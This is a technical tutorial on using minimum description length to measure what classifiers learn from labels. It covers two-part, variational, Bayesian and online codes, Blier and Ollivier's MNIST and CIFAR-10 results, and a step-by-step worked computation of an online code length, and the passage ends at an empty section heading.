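# Measuring what a classifier learns from labelled data with minimum description length

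## What description length is and how a prediction becomes bits

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle from information theory and statistics for judging how well a model accounts for data. It treats learning as compression, because any regularity in the data allows a shorter description. The more regularity a model captures, the fewer bits its shortest description of the data takes. Jorma Rissanen proposed the idea for time series in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), and statisticians have since used it mostly to choose between models of different complexity. Roos notes in the encyclopedia entry *Minimum Description Length Principle* that Wallace and Boulton had made a similar proposal ten years earlier, under the name minimum message length.

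The same idea gives a way to score classifiers. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns to do so from labelled data, which consists of inputs paired with their correct classes. The usual score is accuracy, the share of examples for which the classifier's top-ranked class is correct. The description length of the labels, or code length, is the number of bits needed to send them to someone who already has the inputs. It depends on the probabilities the classifier gives to the classes, not only on which class ranks first, and it includes the bits needed to give the recipient the classifier.

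### The sender and the receiver

Alice has a dataset of inputs and labels. Bob has the same inputs in the same order, but no labels. Alice wants to send him the labels, without error, in as few bits as she can. This is a thought experiment for counting bits, so only the length of the message matters. Hinton and van Camp (1993) applied this setting to neural networks in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. Blier and Ollivier (2018) used it in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* to measure how much modern networks compress the labels they train on.

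The total description length leaves out the bits needed to encode the inputs because a classifier learns to predict labels given inputs, not to predict the inputs themselves (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026, *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*).

Alice and Bob may also agree on anything they like before Alice looks at the labels, and that agreement doesn't count towards the message length. Anything that depends on the labels must be sent in the message. Without this rule, the message length would be meaningless, as Grünwald shows in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*. After seeing the data, Alice can always invent a code in which the single digit "1" stands for exactly those data. Her message is then one bit long, but Bob can't decode it without the codebook.

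### From a probability to a number of bits

A code gives each possible label a string of binary digits. No string may be the beginning of another, so that Bob can tell where each label ends when Alice sends several in a row. For three classes a, b and c, the strings 0, 10 and 11 work.

Short strings are scarce. Giving the string 0 to class a uses up half of all possible messages, namely those that begin with 0, while a two-digit string uses up a quarter and a string of length L uses up a share of 2 to the power −L. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, a fact that information theorists call the Kraft inequality. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so every code corresponds to a probability distribution and every distribution to a code. The strings 0, 10 and 11 match the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Turning the relation round gives the rule on which everything else rests: under the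 code that matches a distribution, a label with probability p costs

$$-\log_2 p \ \text{bits}.$$

A label takes 1 bit to encode if the model gave it probability 1/2, 0.15 bits if it gave 0.9, and 6.64 bits if it gave 0.01. One label predicted at 0.01 therefore takes about as many bits as 44 labels predicted at 0.9. If the model gives the true label probability 0, the code length is infinite, because the code has no string for that label.

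A label can take 0.15 bits, even though nobody can send a fraction of a binary digit, because Alice encodes the whole list at once. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) explains that neural compressors often do this with arithmetic coding, which turns the entire sequence into a single number. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each label, keeps a slice of the current interval proportional to that label's probability. After three labels with probabilities 1/2, 0.9 and 0.01, the remaining slice is 0.0045 wide. Specifying a number inside it takes about −log2 0.0045, or 7.8 bits, which is the sum of the three labels' code lengths. According to Grünwald, if the code covers the sequence as a whole, rounding to whole digits adds at most one bit in total, a negligible amount in a dataset of thousands of labels.

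So for n labels the total is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $p(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the true label of the i-th input. Anyone who has trained a classifier will recognise the sum. It is the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that standard training procedures push down. Its average per label goes by the name of log loss: for the three labels above, log loss is 7.8 / 3 = 2.6 bits. Most software takes natural logarithms and so reports the loss in units called nats. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, convert nats to bits by dividing by ln 2, about 0.693. A log loss of 0.05 nats over 60,000 labels, for instance, comes to 0.072 bits per label and roughly 4,300 bits in all.

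### Two baselines that ignore the inputs

A code length means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is the uniform code, which gives each of K classes probability 1/K and takes $n \log_2 K$ bits to send n labels. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, has 60,000 training labels in ten classes, and Blier and Ollivier put its uniform code at 60,000 × log2 10, or 199 kilobits. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, the uniform code takes 166 kilobits. The uniform code requires no learning, so Alice sends only the labels.

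The second baseline uses the class frequencies but still ignores the inputs. For a set of 10,000 emails, the uniform code uses one bit per label, or 10,000 bits in total. If one email in five is spam, a code that gives "spam" probability 1/5 and "not spam" probability 4/5 uses 2.32 bits for each spam label and 0.32 for each of the others. The average is 0.722 bits per label, and the total is 7,219 bits. Grünwald does the same calculation for a long string of binary digits in which about a fifth are ones.

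The uniform code and the class-frequency code give the same length when the classes are equally common. When the classes are very unequal, the class-frequency code can be much shorter, and a classifier that has learned only that spam is rare will easily beat the uniform code. The class-frequency code is therefore the better baseline for measuring what a model learned from the inputs.

### Why the trained model is not free

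When a network is trained on all the labels, the code length must include the bits needed to send the network as well as its total loss on those labels. Bob needs the trained network to decode the message, and he cannot train it himself without the labels he is waiting for. Hinton and van Camp's sender therefore transmits the weights (the network's adjustable numbers) first.

Leaving out the bits needed to send the weights matters a great deal for networks large enough to memorise their training data. Such a network can reach 100% training accuracy even on random labels, which no code can be expected to compress. Its losses on those labels shrink towards zero because the weights now hold the information about them. Blier and Ollivier calculate that if Alice sends the weights naively, at the usual 32 bits each, a network with a million parameters takes 32 megabits, about 200 times the uniform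 code for CIFAR-10.

The MDL principle puts both costs into one sum. For a hypothesis H and data D, choose the H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

the bits that describe the model plus the bits that describe the data with the model's help. In Grünwald's example, a straight line through a scatter of points is cheap to describe but leaves large errors to spell out, and a polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors but has as many coefficients as there are points. The minimum lies somewhere between them.

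Suppose that in the spam example, half of the 10,000 emails come from senders outside the recipient's address book, and that 35% of those are spam, compared with 5% of the other half. Alice can use one spam rate for everyone or a separate rate for each half. She describes a rate by sending the number of spam messages in the group, which takes log2(m + 1) bits for a group of m emails.

| What Alice's model contains | Bits for the model | Bits for the labels | Total |
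|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (uniform code) | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One spam rate for all emails | 13.3 | 7,219.3 | 7,232.6 |
| One rate for each half | 24.6 | 6,102.3 | 6,126.9 |
| One rate for each email | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Sending the second rate takes about 11 bits and shortens the code for the labels by more than 1,100. In the last row, each email forms its own group with a rate of either 0 or 1. This model fits perfectly but saves nothing, because the list of rates is the list of labels. Choices also add to the message length. If Alice had tried 1,000 features and chosen the address book after looking at the labels, she would need another 10 bits to tell Bob which feature she chose.

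Even 13 bits is more than the spam rate needs. Rissanen showed, in a result that Roos recounts, that the best precision for a parameter is a step of about one over the square root of n, which takes roughly half of log2 n bits, or 6.6 here. This saving is minor for a single rate, but for a network with millions of weights, the result depends heavily on how the model is described. One method, the online code, avoids describing the model by having Alice and Bob both train on the labels already sent.

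### How much the inputs can save

Splitting the emails by address book shortened the code from 0.722 to 0.610 bits per label. No code that uses only the address book can be shorter on average for emails of this kind. The 0.112-bit reduction is the mutual information between the address-book feature and the label.

In general, let H(Y) be the entropy of the labels, which is the average cost of a label under a code that uses the true class frequencies. Let H(Y|X) be the average cost under a code that uses the true probability of each label given its input. Mutual information is the gap between them,

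$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X),$$

or, in words, the number of bits that knowing the input takes off the average cost of the label. If the inputs have no bearing on the labels it is zero. If they settle the labels completely it equals H(Y).

No code has an average length below H(Y|X) bits per label, so the average saving over the class-frequency code cannot exceed the mutual information between inputs and labels. Blier and Ollivier derive this limit but then describe it as a limit on the saving over the uniform code, which is correct only when the classes are equally common. In the spam data, a code can save 0.278 bits per label over the uniform code by using the class frequencies alone, without looking at the emails. The limit holds on average, so a code can beat it by luck on a small dataset. It also assumes that some true distribution generated the data, while computing a code length requires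 no such assumption. The limit is useful even when the mutual information is unknown, because a code that reliably saves 0.1 bits per label over the class-frequency code shows that the inputs carry at least that much information about the labels.

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits the expected log loss into three parts: H(Y|X), which no classifier can remove; a part due to information in the input that the classifier's output discards; and a part due to poor calibration. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. For example, a model that makes ten predictions at 0.7 and gets seven of them right is perfectly calibrated on those ten (Lane, 2025, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*).

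Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use a small case with two equally common inputs. The label is 1 with probability 0.9 for the first input and 0.1 for the second. H(Y) is 1 bit and H(Y|X) is 0.469, so knowing the input can save at most 0.531 bits per label. A model that always predicts 1/2 is perfectly calibrated but saves nothing, because it discards all the information in the input. Another model tells the two inputs apart but predicts 0.99 and 0.01 where the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. It discards no information, and its 90% accuracy is the best possible. But one label in ten is the one it gave probability 0.01, which takes 6.64 bits to encode, so its average code length is 0.677 bits per label. The excess over 0.469 is due to overconfidence and equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as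 Data Compression*, gives the general rule that coding with the wrong distribution takes more bits than the entropy, by exactly that divergence.

These models are fixed, but a classifier improves as it trains on more labels. A learning curve plots its accuracy or loss on unseen examples against the number of training examples. For example, a classifier might reach 60% accuracy after 100 examples, 80% after 1,000 and 85% after 10,000. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) points out that the online code length is closely related to the area under this curve. If the classifier predicts well after 100 labels, Alice can send the rest in few bits each. If it needs 10,000, she sends most of those at close to the class-frequency rate, so the total code is longer even if both classifiers reach the same final accuracy.

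## Choosing a code for a trained classifier

Bob needs a model to decode the labels, but the model depends on labels he does not have yet. The MDL literature offers four solutions to this problem. In a two-part code, Alice sends the parameters themselves. In a variational code, she sends them only as precisely as the labels require. A Bayesian code averages over all possible parameter values, so she sends none. In an online code, Bob trains his own copy of the model on the labels that have already arrived. The code lengths for the spam emails differ by only a few bits out of more than 7,000, but for neural networks they can differ by a factor of thousands.

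### Sending the parameters

The sum L(H) + L(D|H) from the previous section is a two-part code. For a classifier with parameters θ it reads

$$L^{\text{two-part}} = L_{\text{param}}(\theta) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The difficulty is the first term, the number of bits needed to encode the parameters. Suppose Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior α, a probability distribution over parameter values, and on a precision ε for each of the d parameters. The parameters then take −log2(α(θ)ε^d) bits. Halving ε adds one bit per parameter. For a network with a million weights, that is a million bits, about six times the length of the uniform code for the CIFAR-10 training labels.

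A network can be described in fewer bits. One way is to prune the weights that matter least and round off the others, as engineers do to run networks on phones. Li and colleagues (2018) instead restrict training to a random low-dimensional subspace of the weights. Bob can generate the subspace from a shared random seed, so Alice sends only her coordinates within it. Blier and Ollivier converted the published results into code lengths. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 2,900 coordinates at 32 bits each take 92.8 kilobits, compared with 166 kilobits for the uniform code.

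That figure leaves out the labels, and the network's accuracy was only 70%. If the network gave its top class probability 0.7 on every image and split the rest evenly among the other classes, encoding the 50,000 labels would take another 92 kilobits, and the total would exceed the uniform code. The total would be shorter if the network's confidence varied sensibly from image to image, or if the coordinates were stored at lower precision.

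### Sending the parameters vaguely

Hinton and van Camp's solution was to leave the weights imprecise. Alice describes a distribution β over the weights, usually a separate bell curve for each weight with its own centre and width. The code length is

$$L^{\text{var}}_{\beta} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta}\Big[-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big].$$

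The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of β from the prior, in bits. The second is the average code length of the labels when the weights are drawn at random from β.

The bits-back argument explains why sending θ adds only this divergence to the code length. Suppose Alice also has an unrelated message for Bob, a long string of random-looking bits. She uses some of those bits to pick θ from β. She then sends θ at a very fine precision ε, which takes −log2(α(θ)ε^d) bits, and sends the labels using θ. Once Bob has every label, he can repeat Alice's training to get β, then use β and θ to work out which bits she used to pick θ. This gives him −log2(β(θ)ε^d) bits of the unrelated message that Alice doesn't have to send separately, so she subtracts them from the code length. The precision ε cancels out, leaving log2(β(θ)/α(θ)), which on average is the divergence.

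So a weight takes few bits to encode if its exact value doesn't matter. Blier and Ollivier used a prior centred on zero with standard deviation 0.05. With that prior, a weight whose distribution stays equal to the prior takes no bits, while one that has to be close to 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.005, takes 3.3 bits.

Training can minimise this code length directly, with gradient descent on the centres and widths. Blier and Ollivier did so with a network of three hidden layers on MNIST. With the true labels, the total code length fell below that of the uniform code, and about half of it was information in the weights. With random labels, it settled at the length of the uniform code and the weights held no information, although the same network can memorise random labels under ordinary training. This result is correct because, by a counting argument, the chance of saving more than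 21 bits on uniformly random labels is below one in a million, whichever code is used.

### Averaging over the parameters

The Bayesian code weights every parameter setting by its prior probability and encodes the labels with the average:

$$L^{\text{Bayes}} = -\log_2 \int p_\theta(y_{1:n} \mid x_{1:n})\, \alpha(\theta)\, d\theta.$$

For a given prior, the variational code is longer than the Bayesian code by KL(β‖posterior), which is never negative. Here β is the variational code's distribution over parameters, and the posterior is the distribution that Bayes' rule gives from the labels. (Blier and Ollivier print the two distributions in the opposite order, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign.) Nobody can compute the Bayesian code's integral exactly for a deep network, so the variational code serves as a substitute.

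For a single spam rate the integral is easy. With a uniform prior over rates, 2,000 spam messages among 10,000 emails take

$$\log_2(10{,}001) + \log_2\binom{10{,}000}{2{,}000} = 7{,}225.9 \ \text{bits},$$

about 7 bits fewer than the 7,232.6 of the earlier two-part code.

Alice can reach the same length by sending one label at a time. Before each label, she and Bob compute (spam so far + 1) / (emails so far + 2) and use the result as the probability that the next email is spam. The first label takes 1 bit. If two of the first ten emails are spam, the eleventh has probability 3/12 of being spam. Alice never sends a spam rate, because Bob works it out from the labels he already has. *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression* (He and Lin, 2020) writes the Bayesian code in general as a sequence of such predictions. It contrasts this with a plug-in code, which predicts each item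 with a single fitted parameter setting instead of an average over all settings.

### Letting Bob retrain

The online code for a neural network is a plug-in code. Alice and Bob agree on the learner, including the random seed, so that identical labels produce identical networks on both sides. They also choose the points t1 < t2 < … < tS = n at which to retrain. Alice sends the first t1 labels with the uniform code. Both of them train on those labels, and she sends the next block using the resulting network's probabilities. Bob decodes that block and adds it to his training set, they both train again, and so on to the end. The total is

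$$L^{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\hat\theta_s}(y_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}} \mid x_{t_s+1:t_{s+1}}),$$

where θ̂_s is the result of training on the first t_s labels. No weights appear in the message. Alice pays for the model indirectly, through the poor predictions it makes while it has few labels to learn from.

Two lines of work led to this code. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, proposed the prequential approach to statistics, which judges a method by how well it forecasts each observation from the earlier ones. The word combines "predictive" and "sequential" (Dawid, *Prequential Analysis*). Because no observation is used to forecast itself, the score avoids the optimism of testing a model on its own training data. Rissanen reached the same idea from data compression in the same year. A sender who fits parameters to the whole sequence must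 transmit them too, but one who re-estimates them from past data need not, because the receiver knows the rule and can compute them. According to *Prequential MDL for Causal Structure Learning with Neural Networks* (2021), Lehtokangas and colleagues were perhaps the first to apply such a code to neural networks, using it in 1993 to choose a network's size.

Strictly speaking, the code length should also include the bits needed to describe the learner. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) adds a term L(M) for the program that defines the architecture, starting weights, optimiser and data augmentation. People usually drop this term, which does little harm when the candidates are variants of one recipe, since picking the best of 1,000 hyperparameter settings takes only 10 bits. The term matters more when the learners are very different, or when someone has tuned the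 recipe at length to suit the labels that Alice is sending.

### Blier and Ollivier's comparison

In 2018 Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For the two-part codes they used published networks and counted only the weights, so those figures are lower bounds. For the variational code they trained small fully connected and convolutional networks. For the online code they trained networks ranging from a two-layer perceptron to a 13-layer convolutional network, and retrained them at 13 points, doubling the number of labels each time, from 8 to 32,768 on MNIST and from 10 to 40,960 on CIFAR-10. Each result they reported for the variational and online codes comes from the network and settings that gave the shortest code.

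| Code | MNIST, kilobits | MNIST test accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part, 32-bit weights | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Two-part, random slice | over 9.28 | 90% | over 92.8 | 70% |
| Variational | 22.2 or 24.1 | 98.2% or 95.5% | 89.0 | 66.5% or 61.6% |
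| Online | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

The double entries are there because the paper gives inconsistent figures. Its main table gives the variational code 22.2 kilobits and 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, while the text and an appendix table give 24.1 kilobits and 95.5%. The CIFAR-10 accuracy differs in the same way. The paper also describes the online code as six times shorter on MNIST, which fits 24.1 kilobits better. The codes rank in the same order with either set of figures.

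With 32-bit weights, the two-part code takes more than 40 times as many bits as sending the labels plainly on MNIST, and more than 2,500 times as many on CIFAR-10. The online code has a compression factor of 49 on MNIST and 3.7 on CIFAR-10, which Blier and Ollivier report as the inverse, 0.02 and 0.27. The online code's networks are also the most accurate on MNIST and level with the best on CIFAR-10. The experiment shows that networks with this many parameters can compress their labels.

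The online figures are also upper bounds, and better training lowers them. Letting Alice switch between models from block to block cut the CIFAR-10 code to 34.6 kilobits. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) trained one network continuously, replaying earlier examples as new ones came in and adjusting its confidence as it went. They report code lengths of 2,100 nats on MNIST and 22,100 on CIFAR-10, or about 3.0 and 31.9 kilobits.

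### When the codes ought to agree

Classical theory predicts none of these gaps. In the spam example, the best single rate encodes the labels in 7,219.3 bits, and the Bayesian code takes 6.64 bits more. Half of log2 10,000 is also 6.64. In general, for a model with d parameters, the two-part, Bayesian and online codes all have length

$$L = n\,H(Y \mid X) + \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + O(1),$$

where O(1) stands for terms that stop growing as n does. The middle term is Rissanen's half of log2 n bits for each parameter, which every one of these codes pays in some form. Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, reach a similar conclusion for the Bayesian code, the predictive code and one based on normalised maximum likelihood, which all achieve the same optimum up to vanishing terms.

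Blier and Ollivier list the conditions. The data must come from some setting of the model, different settings must give different predictions, the prior must be suitable, and the fitted model must use all d dimensions. At each step, the online code must also predict with either the parameters that best fit the data so far or the most probable parameters given those data and the prior.

Deep networks meet none of these conditions. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. Dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and early stopping keep training from reaching the best fit. The formula also applies as n grows with d fixed, but a network may have far more weights than labels.

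The formula fits badly. If the images completely determined the MNIST labels, the first term would be zero. With 60,000 labels, each parameter would take 7.9 bits, so the online code's 4.10 kilobits would be enough for about 520 parameters. But the network had 65,536 weights between its two fully connected layers of 256 units each.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, replace d/2 with a number λ, called the learning coefficient. They prove that for a singular model, one in which many parameter settings give the same predictions, there is a two-part code whose excess over the ideal length is λ log n plus smaller terms. The learning coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameter settings shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss goes to zero. It equals d/2 if every parameter matters independently, but a model with two parameters,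 one of which does nothing, has a λ of 1/2 instead of 1. The code gives short descriptions to predictions that many parameter settings produce. The theorem assumes that the data come from the model and shows only that such a code exists, but it explains how a network with a million weights could have a short description.

### Why the variational code failed on images and worked on probes

Blier and Ollivier's variational codes were long even though training had minimised their length directly. They suggest that the optimisation may not have found the best β, or that independent Gaussians cannot approximate the true posterior well. A third possibility is that the exact Bayesian code is itself longer than the online one. They doubt that the prior was the cause, because several Gaussian priors gave similar results.

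He and Lin find that the prior matters. In their experiment, a network learned to generate MNIST digits one class at a time, and the Bayesian code did well only when the prior's standard deviation was close to 0.1. It did best with the prior term left out, but then it is no longer a Bayesian code. They also note that the prior's share of the total code length shrinks as data accumulate, so a poorly chosen prior does the most harm on short sequences. Because their task was compressing images in ten large steps, their result doesn't directly contradict Blier and Ollivier's test on labels. They agree with Blier and Ollivier that simple Gaussians are a poor match for a posterior with many separate peaks.

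The variational code gives poor results on images, but this problem largely disappears on probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov predicted parts of speech from three layers of the language model ELMo. The variational code took 163, 85 and 103 kilobits, while the online code took 173, 96 and 115. Voita and Titov used a different variational method from Blier and Ollivier's, with a prior that favours removing whole neurons, and they guess that Blier and Ollivier's method caused the poor results on images.

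That may well be right, but the two experiments differ in other ways. A probe starts from representations that a large model has already learned, so the rule it must find can be simple. Pruning reduced one of Voita and Titov's probes, trained on 950,000 labels, from about two million weights to roughly 17,000. A network for CIFAR-10 must learn what objects such as cats look like from 50,000 labelled photographs. The online code also used larger networks on CIFAR-10, and its best one used data augmentation and batch normalisation. Separating these explanations would require running the same variational method on both kinds of task, which neither paper did.

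### Two-part codes for large models

Two-part codes compress much better when there are many labels per parameter. Language models predict text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and are commonly trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Weights rounded to 4 bits then add only 0.2 bits per token, whereas a uniform code over GPT-2's vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens takes about 15.6. An image classifier with a million weights and 50,000 labelled images in 10 classes instead has 20 parameters per label. Even at one bit per weight, sending the model would take six times as many bits as sending the labels with a uniform code.

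Urdshals and colleagues tested how coarse such rounding can be in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. At many training checkpoints, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5 and compared it with an estimate of λ. Models with a higher λ needed finer rounding, and the relationship was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² of 0.98, with some checkpoints left out of the fit). They warn that the estimates of λ are sensitive to the settings used to compute them and probably differ from the true values.

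With rounding, the code length grows with the number of weights, however little they have learned. The online code also encodes every unpredictable detail of the training set, which is a weakness when the aim is to describe the model rather than the data. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems. A student model generates candidate batches of training data from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher model picks one. Alice sends only the index of the chosen batch. Bob regenerates that batch from the seed and trains his copy of the student on it, and the process repeats. Each index takes about as many bits as the divergence between teacher and student, so the message length depends only on what the student has yet to learn.

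For language models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the codes take close to one bit per parameter, and fewer bits per parameter as models grow. With 100 million parameters and 2 billion tokens of training data, they are roughly 10 to 100 times shorter per token than the online code. These lengths are calculated, because choosing the batches would take time exponential in the divergence. The method also encodes the student, which only approximates the teacher.

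To send labels this way, Alice would use the new code for L_param and then encode the labels using the student's predictions. Qiu and colleagues tested generative models of text and images, but no classifiers. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the model part of such a description to measure how much structure a dataset contains.

For classifiers, the more immediate opportunity is fine-tuning, which adapts a large pretrained model to a new task. Alice and Bob can agree on the pretrained model beforehand, so only the changes count toward the message length. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result by Aghajanyan and colleagues (2021) in which 200 trainable numbers were enough to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to within 90% of its full fine-tuned performance on one task. At 32 bits each, those numbers take 6,400 bits.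 Sending 10,000 two-class labels without a model takes at most 10,000 bits, so a dataset of that size could be just large enough for fine-tuning to shorten the total message.

### Which code to use

For a network trained in the ordinary way, the online code is the sensible default. It gave the shortest code lengths on images, and it needs no change to the model or the loss function. It requires several training runs, but Blier and Ollivier's 13 runs on MNIST used 65,528 examples in total, about as many as one run on the full dataset. The main drawback is that the code length depends on the order of the labels and on when the learner retrains.

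The variational code is useful when the size of the model is of interest. One training run gives separate code lengths for the weights and the labels and, with a suitable prior, a pruned network to inspect. However, the model must be Bayesian, and Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 epochs to let the pruning work. A long variational code is only weak evidence that a task is hard, because a poor choice of β, the distribution over the weights, also lengthens the code. It is therefore worth checking the result against an online code.

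When the integral has a formula, as with class frequencies or tables of counts, the Bayesian code is exact and needs no training. It is the natural way to compute the class-frequency baseline because it includes the bits for learning the frequencies. Two-part codes suit models with few parameters, such as a short list of rules. They also suit small changes to a large model that the sender and receiver already have.

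Alice can compute the message length under all four codes, send the shortest message, and use 2 more bits to tell Bob which code she chose.

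## Computing an online code length from losses, step by step

The length of an online code is a sum of log losses, so ordinary training software can compute it without an encoder. The only strict requirement is that each loss come from a model that has not yet trained on the label it predicts.

### Training on growing blocks

For n labels in K classes, the block-wise procedure goes as follows.

1. Fix the learner: architecture, starting weights, training procedure, hyperparameter rule and random seed.
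2. Shuffle the examples once, using the seed, and keep that order.
3. Choose the block ends t1 < t2 < … < tS = n, for instance by doubling.
4. Count t1 log2 K bits for the first block, which Alice sends with the uniform code.
5. Train the learner from its starting weights on every label up to the latest block end.
6. Freeze the resulting model and sum −log2 p over the labels of the next block, where p is the probability it gives to the true label.
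7. Add that block to the training set, repeat steps 5 and 6 until no blocks remain, and add up the block totals.

Steps 2 and 3 must not depend on the labels. If Alice sorted the examples by class, Bob could work out most of the labels from the order of the inputs, without Alice sending any bits for them. A data file already sorted by class causes a different problem, because the first model trains on a single class and gives the next class a probability near zero. Randomly shuffling the examples once prevents both problems.

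In step 4, the uniform code covers the labels that arrive before there is anything to train on. Yang and colleagues instead use the network's predictions before training on any labels, which makes sense for a pretrained model whose first guesses are already good. The first block is usually so small that the choice matters little. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, the first block held 0.1% of 950,000 part-of-speech labels. With 45 classes, those 950 labels take about 5 kilobits, out of 96 kilobits for the layer with the shortest code.

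Step 5 allows any amount of tuning on labels that Bob already has. At each stage, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, set aside 10% of the available labels and used them to choose hyperparameters and the number of training epochs (passes through the data). Bob can make the same choices from the same labels. Alice may also use the next block's labels to choose, but then she must include her choice in the message. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues trained ten kinds of model at each stage and encoded each block with the one that gave the shortest code. Naming one model out of ten takes 3.3 bits, so over eight blocks the choices added 27 bits to the message.

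In pseudocode, the procedure is a short loop:

```
function block_code_length(x, y, ends, K, seed):
    x, y = shuffle(x, y, seed)
    bits = ends[1] * log2(K)
    for s = 1 to S - 1:
        model = train(x[1 : ends[s]], y[1 : ends[s]], seed)
        for i = ends[s] + 1 to ends[s + 1]:
            bits = bits - log2(model.probability(y[i], given x[i]))
    return bits
```

### Two learners with the same final loss

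Suppose that a dataset has 1,600 labels in four classes and that the blocks end at 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. The uniform code takes 2 bits per label, or 3,200 bits. Two learners, A and B, go through the procedure with these results:

| Labels in block | Labels trained on | Uniform code, bits | A: loss per label | A: bits | B: loss per label | B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
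| 101–200 | 100 | 200 | 1.6 | 160 | 2.1 | 210 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 400 | 1.2 | 240 | 1.9 | 380 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 800 | 0.8 | 320 | 1.2 | 480 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 1,600 | 0.5 | 400 | 0.5 | 400 |
| Total | | 3,200 | | 1,320 | | 1,670 |

The compression factor is 3,200 / 1,320 = 2.42 for learner A and 1.92 for learner B. After training on 800 labels, both have a loss of 0.5 bits, so comparing their losses at that point would show no difference. The 350-bit gap in code length comes entirely from the earlier blocks, where B needed more labels to predict as well as A.

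B's second block takes 210 bits, more than the uniform code, so after training on 100 labels B predicts worse than a uniform guess. This usually happens because a model is confident and often wrong. Recalibrating B's probabilities would help.

Most software reports the mean loss in nats, so its output needs two conversions to match the table. Learner A's five losses would appear as 1.386, 1.109, 0.832, 0.555 and 0.347. Multiplying each by its block size and adding up gives 915 nats, and dividing by ln 2 gives 1,320 bits. Someone who forgot to divide by ln 2 would compare 915 with 3,200 and report a compression factor of 3.50. Someone who averaged the five losses without weighting them by block size would get 1.22 bits per label instead of 0.825, and a total of 1,952 bits.

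Bornschein and colleagues report a code length of 87,000 nats for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The same conversion gives 125.5 kilobits, compared with 332 for the uniform code, so the compression factor is 2.65.

### The total as an area

The table can also be plotted as a learning curve, with the number of training labels seen so far on the x-axis and the average log loss on the next block on the y-axis. The fourth block becomes a rectangle 400 labels wide and 0.8 bits high, with an area of 320 bits. The five rectangles form a descending staircase, and the area under it is the code length. The area between A's staircase and B's is the 350-bit difference between their code lengths.

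With one label per block, each step of the staircase is one label wide, and the total is the sum of the losses at training-set sizes 0 to n − 1. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that on average this sum equals the sum of the test losses at those sizes, provided that the order of the examples carries no information. For a model trained on the first 399 labels, the 400th is another unseen example, so its expected loss is that model's expected test loss. The online code therefore traces the learning curve without a separate test set. When they checked this on the language model GPT-2, the sums matched curves measured on held-out text to within 1.5%.

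When loss falls with more training data, longer blocks make the total larger. Label 800 might have taken fewer than 0.8 bits under a model trained on the 799 labels before it, but Alice encodes it with a model trained on only 400. If A's loss falls steadily, retraining after every label would save at most 280 bits over the first 800 labels, because the loss within a block cannot drop below its value at the start of the next. Perez and colleagues therefore call the block-wise total an upper bound on the length of the label-by-label code. The bound can fail if more data makes the learner worse. B predicts worse than the uniform code after 100 labels, so encoding block one with B retrained after each label might well have taken more than the 200 bits in the table.

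Learning curves often have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which every doubling of the training set has the same width. On such a plot, A's last block is as wide as its second, though it holds eight times as many labels and takes 400 bits, compared with 160 for the second. The area under the curve equals the code length only if the axis is linear and the curve shows log loss rather than accuracy.

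Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, divide the area under the loss curve with a horizontal line at the final model's loss. The area below the line is the number of bits the labels would take if Bob had the final model from the start. They interpret the area above the line as the length of the model's description, so in their terms a simple model is one that a learner finds from few examples.

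### The cost in training runs

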